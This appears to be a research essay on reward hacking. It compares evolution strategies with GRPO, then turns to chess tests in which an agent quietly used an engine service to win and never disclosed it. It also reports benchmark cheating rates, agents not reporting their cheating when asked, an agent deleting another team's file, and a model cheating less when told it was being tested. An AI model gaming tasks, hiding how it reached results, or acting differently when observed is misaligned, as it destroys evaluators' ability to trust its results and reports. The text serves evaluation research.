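Qiu and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from what each method randomises. GRPO draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so it occasionally samples a nonsense symbol. If the answer containing that symbol earns a high reward, the update makes the symbol more likely. Their version of ES randomises the weights instead and always takes the most probable token, so a nonsense symbol can be rewarded only if the change in weights makes it the most probable token.

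Their other explanation is that ES scores a neighbourhood of parameter settings instead of a single one. It tries to raise the average reward of the variants around θ:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

An exploit that breaks when the weights change slightly adds little to this average. Suppose a model has just one parameter and there are three regions where it earns a reward, with zero everywhere else. An honest solution earns 1 and an exploit earns 3:

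| Centre of the search | Reward at the centre | Average reward, σ = 1 | Average reward, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest region, 4 wide | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Narrow exploit, 0.2 wide | 3 | 0.24 | 2.86 |
| Broad exploit, 4 wide | 3 | 2.86 | 3.00 |

With σ = 1, only 8% of the variants around the narrow exploit land on it, so its average reward is a quarter of the honest region's. The exploit's reward would have to be about 12 times the honest reward for its average to be higher. With σ = 0.05, most variants land on the exploit, so averaging no longer protects against it. A broad exploit has a higher average than the honest region at both values of σ.

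If a single variant finds a hack, ES moves towards that variant more than any other, as one participant in the forum discussion objected, but the move is small. Qiu and colleagues convert rewards to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each variant is from the generation's average. If one of 30 variants finds an exploit and the other 29 tie, its z-score is √29, or about 5.4, however large its reward. With their step size of half the noise size, the model moves 0.5 × 5.4/30, or about 9% of the way to that variant. The next generation must find the exploit again, which is unlikely if it is narrow.

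The neighbourhood argument builds on *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Finite differences estimate the slope at a single point by changing the parameters by tiny amounts. In one of the paper's test landscapes, reward rises along a path that steadily narrows. Finite differences follow it to the end, while ES with σ = 0.12 stops early because too many variants fall off the path. Stopping early is useful if the path leads to an exploit, but it also prevents ES from reaching the best player if that is where the path leads.

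The central model can also score badly when its variants have a high average reward. In another landscape, reward is high around a ring and zero in the hole. With large enough noise, ES settles in the middle of the hole, because most of its variants then land on the ring. Anyone who released the central model would get one that earns no reward.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5% of individuals, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When they added noise to the weights of networks with similar scores, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks kept the least, even when they were tested with the smaller mutations used in their own training. Selecting the best individuals therefore did not provide the robustness that averaging did.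 None of these networks was hacking, so the experiment supports only the claim that ES finds robust solutions.

### Exploits that survive averaging

The Q\*bert exploit resembles the broad exploit in the table. The evolution strategy that found it scored only networks with noise in their weights, so the exploit must have worked in a fair number of them. It did not need to work in most, because the bug gave nearly a million points, while the best network trained with the strategy of Salimans and colleagues scored 12,775. If only 1.3% of the noisy networks triggered the bug and the rest scored nothing, their average score would still be about 12,775.

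The strategy that found the bug was even more permissive, because only its top 50 variants affect the update, so an exploit's failure in the others does not count against it. In the strategy of Salimans and colleagues, low-scoring variants also affect the update, so an exploit has to work in more variants to dominate it. Networks trained with that strategy did not find the bug, but this may be luck, since two of the three runs of the other strategy did not find it either.

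Champion selection lacks even this partial protection. When a program's own score decides whether it enters an archive, it can enter even if a slightly altered copy would fail.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared a population search with reinforcement learning on a task that rewards finding loopholes. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, without the later fixes, and rewarded a language model for strategies that produced good outcomes under the rules. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.3% of the known loopholes. With the same budget, a search that mutated and recombined written strategies found 53.4%, slightly less than the 53.8% from sampling many strategies, so evolution added little to what the model could already find. The search changed text instead of weights, so this result doesn't test the neighbourhood argument,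 but it does show that a population search can still find exploits.

### Are hacks fragile in large models?

Averaging helps only if hacks are more fragile than honest solutions. Participants in the forum discussion doubted that they are, because the reward does not distinguish a hack from any other solution that scores well. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for their explanation. One test would be to add noise to the weights of the models that learned to write nonsense under GRPO and see whether their reward falls faster than that of honest models.

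Research on reinforcement learning provides indirect support. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy. In one run, a small model learned to solve maths problems with a second model as the judge. The true reward collapsed just as the slope of the proxy grew steeper, and penalising steep slopes prevented the collapse. However, their theory does not rule out broad exploits, where the proxy is flat but wrong.

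*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models on number puzzles with ES and compared every variant with its unaltered parent. Partway through training, all 30 variants were usually worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. ES had therefore moved the model to a point that scored much better than its neighbours. This complicates the simple version of the argument, which suggests that ES searches for broad regions of high scores.

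The number of parameters explains this. Random changes to billions of weights all have almost exactly the same overall size, so around a peak that is equally steep in every direction, all 30 scores fall by about the same amount. The z-scores remove that shared loss, so only the differences between variants guide the update. ES can therefore still move toward a sharp exploit if scores around it fall less in some directions than in others. The narrow exploit in the table had no such differences, because everything just outside it scored zero. The table also compares the averages of distant regions, whereas ES compares only the variants around its current position.

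Dailey and colleagues also tested a kind of champion selection, in which the model took a small step towards the best of the 30 variants and ignored the rest. The model improved, but less than with the usual weighted average. They did not test for hacking, so it is unclear whether the two methods also differ in how much hacking they produce.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that ES leaves the original model largely intact. The study used the ES code of Qiu and colleagues on smaller models. After 500 updates on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Accuracy on an older language task fell by about 10% under ES and stayed stable under GRPO. The brevity experiment found low drift, but it measured drift only on answers to eight short questions and could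 easily have missed such damage. Forgetting is a different problem from reward hacking, though the training reward doesn't measure it either.

Abdi and colleagues also found GRPO more accurate than ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, the two teams got similar accuracy from ES (15.2% and 16.8%), but GRPO reached 37.6% in Abdi's study and at most 14.9% in the earlier one. Since the reinforcement learning setup can change accuracy that much, it could also change how often the trained model hacks.

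### When reinforcement learning does not hack

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to make hacking emerge in a word-guessing game, all using GRPO rather than evolution. The player has to find a secret word using coloured tiles that mark correct letters. The proxy rewarded those tiles, while the true objective was to solve the game quickly. A player could exploit the proxy by collecting tiles and delaying the solution.

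In the early attempts, the exploit scored only 0.03 to 0.04 more than normal play, and several of the trained models became better solvers instead. A small advantage does not explain the last two failures, because the proxy in those runs added up the points from every turn, and a realistic exploiter could score about 1.2 more than a fast solver, who scored 2.0 to 2.1. In the sixth run, games lengthened to an average of six turns but were back to 3.75 by the end. The seventh run had no penalty for drift and still did not meet the test for hacking, but that test used the average proxy per turn, so it could have missed a player that scored more just by playing longer.

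The network could hack. After training on examples from a scripted exploiter, one version's proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527 while its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. It also solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0%, so counting solved games would have made it look like an improvement. Another apparent case of hacking was due to chance. The true score fell by 0.051 in the first test, but two repetitions of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The seven attempts used a small model and one random seed, so they are weak evidence of how often reinforcement learning hacks in general.

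GRPO reliably leads to hacking elsewhere. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO trained a model against a flawed automatic checker. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The model was already exploiting the checker in 56.2% of its answers when this training began, so GRPO had many examples to reinforce, whereas the Wordle runs began with a competent solver.

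How often a method produces hacking on one task therefore depends partly on the starting model and on how much reward the exploit gets. The flawed checker would be a better test of ES than short answers are, because models trained with reinforcement learning exploit it in every run, and honest work gets much less reward than the exploit. ES could start from the same model and use the same reward as the reinforcement learning runs, with correct answers as the held-out measure.

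## Chess agents that use an engine: what a match result cannot show

Wins are a proxy for an agent's chess skill, even though designers usually trust them more than shaped points or an automatic checker. The proxy fails if the agent gets its moves from somewhere else, as happened in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Researchers gave the finished model a chess game as a test and had not evolved it to play chess, so the results concern what a match can measure, not the effects of selection.

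In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of the models tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

### Twenty games, nineteen wins

Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs ran the first of the 2026 tests. The agent plays White against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. It can run commands on the computer that hosts the game, and it can find a service there that analyses positions and recommends moves if it looks around. The instructions describe the game as an evaluation of the agent's ability to play chess and give credit only for a win. They don't mention or forbid the engine service. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, which describes a smaller follow-up, reports that the agent in Valentine's test used an engine in 10 of 10 games with one version and 8 of 10 with the next.

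Hoang (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. The agent used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. An engine helped choose the moves on both sides, so the record does not show that the language model itself is far stronger than Stockfish.

Hoang then changed the instructions to refer to "your own ability" and linked those words to a short file. The file defined the phrase as what the agent can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, and did not mention engines. In five games, the agent read the file first, never used the engine and lost every time.

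To find a shorter wording, Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions in three games each, picked the five most promising and played ten new games with each:

| Change to the instructions | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your own reasoning" replaces "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
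| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The new games guard against the winner's curse, because if an agent uses the engine in 30% of games under a given wording, there is a 34% chance that it won't use it in any of three games.

The samples are small, but they show that the definition made a difference. Five of the 25 games had no engine use, and they were exactly the five played with the definition. If the definition had no effect, the probability of this would be 1 in 53,130. The samples are too small to show how reliable the definition is. No engine use in five games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 52%, and no use in ten games with a rate of up to about 31%, so the first four rows of the table do not establish which wording is best.

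The follow-up by echohive had a much lower starting rate, with engine use in 3 of 10 games under Valentine's original instructions. The difference from 20 of 20 is too large to be chance. The follow-up used a lower reasoning setting and different software to run the agent, and either could be the cause. The model therefore has no single rate of engine use for one experiment to measure.

### A broken rule or an unclear one

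On one reading, the agent violated an intention that was obvious from the task. A test of chess ability makes little sense unless the player chooses the moves, and Hoang accepts that the original instructions reasonably imply this. As further evidence, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes earlier models that exploited scoring bugs on other tasks but showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

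The agent did not mention the engine, which fits this reading, but an agent that treated the engine as an ordinary tool might not mention it either. One of the agents in the follow-up wrote during its game that it would check candidate moves with Stockfish, then ran 63 searches and won.

Hoang suggests instead that the instructions were ambiguous. OpenAI trained the model to use tools, so the model could plausibly treat available tools as part of its ability. The rest of the instructions make this more plausible, because they list Python and a chess library as available and describe the aim as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. An agent that finds an engine and wins with it has, in a sense, demonstrated that ability.

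The experiment with the definition cannot show whether the agent misunderstood the task or understood the intention but treated anything the instructions did not rule out as allowed. In either case, the agent would stop using the engine once the instructions were clear. The result counts only against the harsher view that the agent would use the engine whatever it was told.

A second condition in the follow-up, which bears more directly on the question, put a 95-word appeal to honesty and integrity before the instructions, without defining anything or mentioning engines. The agent did not use the engine in any of the ten games and lost them all. If this effect is real, the agent could work out the intention for itself. But a difference as large as 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 would arise by chance about one time in five. A simple further test would be to show the original instructions to fresh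 copies of the model, before any game, and ask whether they permit an engine.

In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that ambiguity does little to reassure a user. Hoang could try many phrasings and see which one worked, but someone who relies on an agent for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. This is a good reason not to trust the agent, but it does not show that the agent knowingly broke a rule.

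### Lower cheating rates in newer models

In December 2026, news reports said that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same benchmark:

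| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would leave a chess engine alone, because the scenarios are everyday jobs, such as freeing space in shared file storage. In that scenario, one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

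Low rates may also depend on whether a model can tell that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

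The choice of scenarios also matters. On a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark.

### What a referee needs besides the result

Hamin and Edelman, who work on evaluations at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say an agent cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is implemented, and so makes the measurement invalid. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent understood, so by it the 19 wins are invalid as a test of the agent's own chess under either reading.

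A referee first needs a rule stated in advance. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating all the rules the evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. If some models exploit ambiguity in the rules more than others, the scores partly measure that tendency. Rules can also be too strict. CAISI once told agents in a security test not to look up any additional details of a vulnerability, then realised that human experts would normally download and inspect the software's source code. The new rule allows that but forbids looking up published analyses and attack code.

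In chess, the rule "choose your own moves" would still be ambiguous. An agent with Python could write a small search program and play the moves it outputs. Some evaluators would count that as the agent's ability and others would not, so the rule has to specify whether it is allowed.

Evaluators also need a log of the agent's commands, which would show each call to the engine service. Asking the agent is not enough, because the British government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

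Someone has to read the log, and language models can do much of that work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. The chess games would be unambiguous only with a clear rule about engines. CAISI recommends combining several such judges, giving them examples of what does and does not count, and marking rule-breaking solutions as failures so that ignoring a rule cannot raise a score.

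Another option is to deliberately give agents an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into coding tasks so that software can automatically identify when an agent uses them. The chess test works similarly, because a detector can record each search on the engine service. The detector would miss an agent that found some other source of moves.

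Agents that write chess programs need a different check. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), coding agents wrote chess engines in many programming languages, and the researchers audited the code for copied work and imported engine libraries. Of 29 engines, 27 passed. One meant to be written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, silently relied on a Python chess library.

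Most of the agents also overestimated their engines' strength, by 200 to 1,100 Elo points. An engine overrated by 200 points scores about 24% against an opponent when its predicted score is 50%. The cause was a weakness in the test matches the agents set up, not cheating, but the errors are still a reason for someone other than the agents to run the matches used to judge the engines.

### When every candidate loses

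Even when the rule is enforced, match results may not show how well the agent plays. Without the engine, the agent lost to Stockfish in all five of Hoang's games with the full definition and in all ten games that followed the appeal to integrity. Those losses reflect the agent's own play, but a better player would probably have lost every game too.

Suppose one player is 800 Elo points weaker than the opponent and another is 1,200 points weaker. Their expected scores are about 1% and 0.1%. Ignoring draws, the first has a 61% chance of losing all 50 games of a match and the second has a 95% chance, so both will often score zero. Yet the first would score about 91% against the second. Using these matches for selection would bring back the bootstrap problem, with every candidate tied.

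Peng and Wang (2026), in *OptiArena*, ran into this with programs that play board games. Their setup does involve selection. A language model edits a program five times, usually starting from the best version so far, and the best candidate then plays 50 held-out games. They wanted to measure how much of the gap between a weak starting program and a competent one each model had closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{P_{\text{final}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{competent}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

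P is the win rate against a fixed opponent. In Othello and in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, the weak program and the competent program both won 0% of their games, so the formula divides by zero.

The normalized score worked in Breakthrough, a racing game with pawn-like pieces, where the two programs won 0% and 12% of their games. Two models scored 1.33, better than the competent program. But that score corresponds to a 16% win rate, or 8 wins in 50 games, where a 12% rate would give 6, and a difference of two wins could easily be luck.

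For the other board games, Peng and Wang judged the moves instead of the results:

| Game | What counts as a good move | Average over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | One that a perfect solver rates best or joint best | 82% |
| Othello | The one that the engine Edax would play | 39% |
| Hex | The one that the engine MoHex would play | 4% |

Connect 4 is a solved game, so the program BitBully can calculate the true value of every move and serve as an oracle. The benchmark has no such oracle for Othello and Hex on these boards, only strong engines that output one move per position. In Othello, a move that differs from the choice of the engine, Edax, gets no credit even if it is just as good. Similarly, the 4% in Hex does not mean that 96% of the moves were bad, because several moves on the 121-cell board may be about equally strong.

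Judging moves can also show that a win rate is misleading. Five of the twelve models improved the weak Connect 4 program's win rate against a depth-limited version of BitBully. Two of the five also raised the program's share of optimal moves, two left that share unchanged, and one lowered it. Peng and Wang suggest that the edited programs may have exploited the opponent's limited depth rather than come closer to perfect play.

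That may be right, but an average over moves can also miss a real change in play. About 81% of the weak program's moves were already optimal, yet it won only 6% of its games, because a few badly timed mistakes are enough to lose. An edit that removed the decisive mistakes and added some harmless ones could raise the win rate without changing the average. Measuring how much each move worsens the player's position, which Peng and Wang also do in Connect 4, helps to distinguish decisive mistakes from harmless ones.

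### How agreement could become a proxy

Peng and Wang calculate these measures from recorded games after the search, and the language model never receives the solver's values. If selection used agreement with an engine instead, a program could raise its score without playing better. Its moves influence many of the positions it will face, so it could steer towards ones with an obvious reply, or prolong a lost game in which nearly every move is forced. Selection would also penalise a program for finding a better move than the engine's.

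Training on an engine's judgements can still produce strong players. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes language models that trained on positions annotated by Stockfish and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess. The rating is persuasive because it comes from games, whereas agreement with Stockfish would only have shown how closely the models copied their training data.

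Measuring how often the agent's moves matched Stockfish's would not have exposed the engine use in the chess test either, because an agent that plays whatever Stockfish recommends would get a perfect score. The log of its commands would still show where the moves came from.
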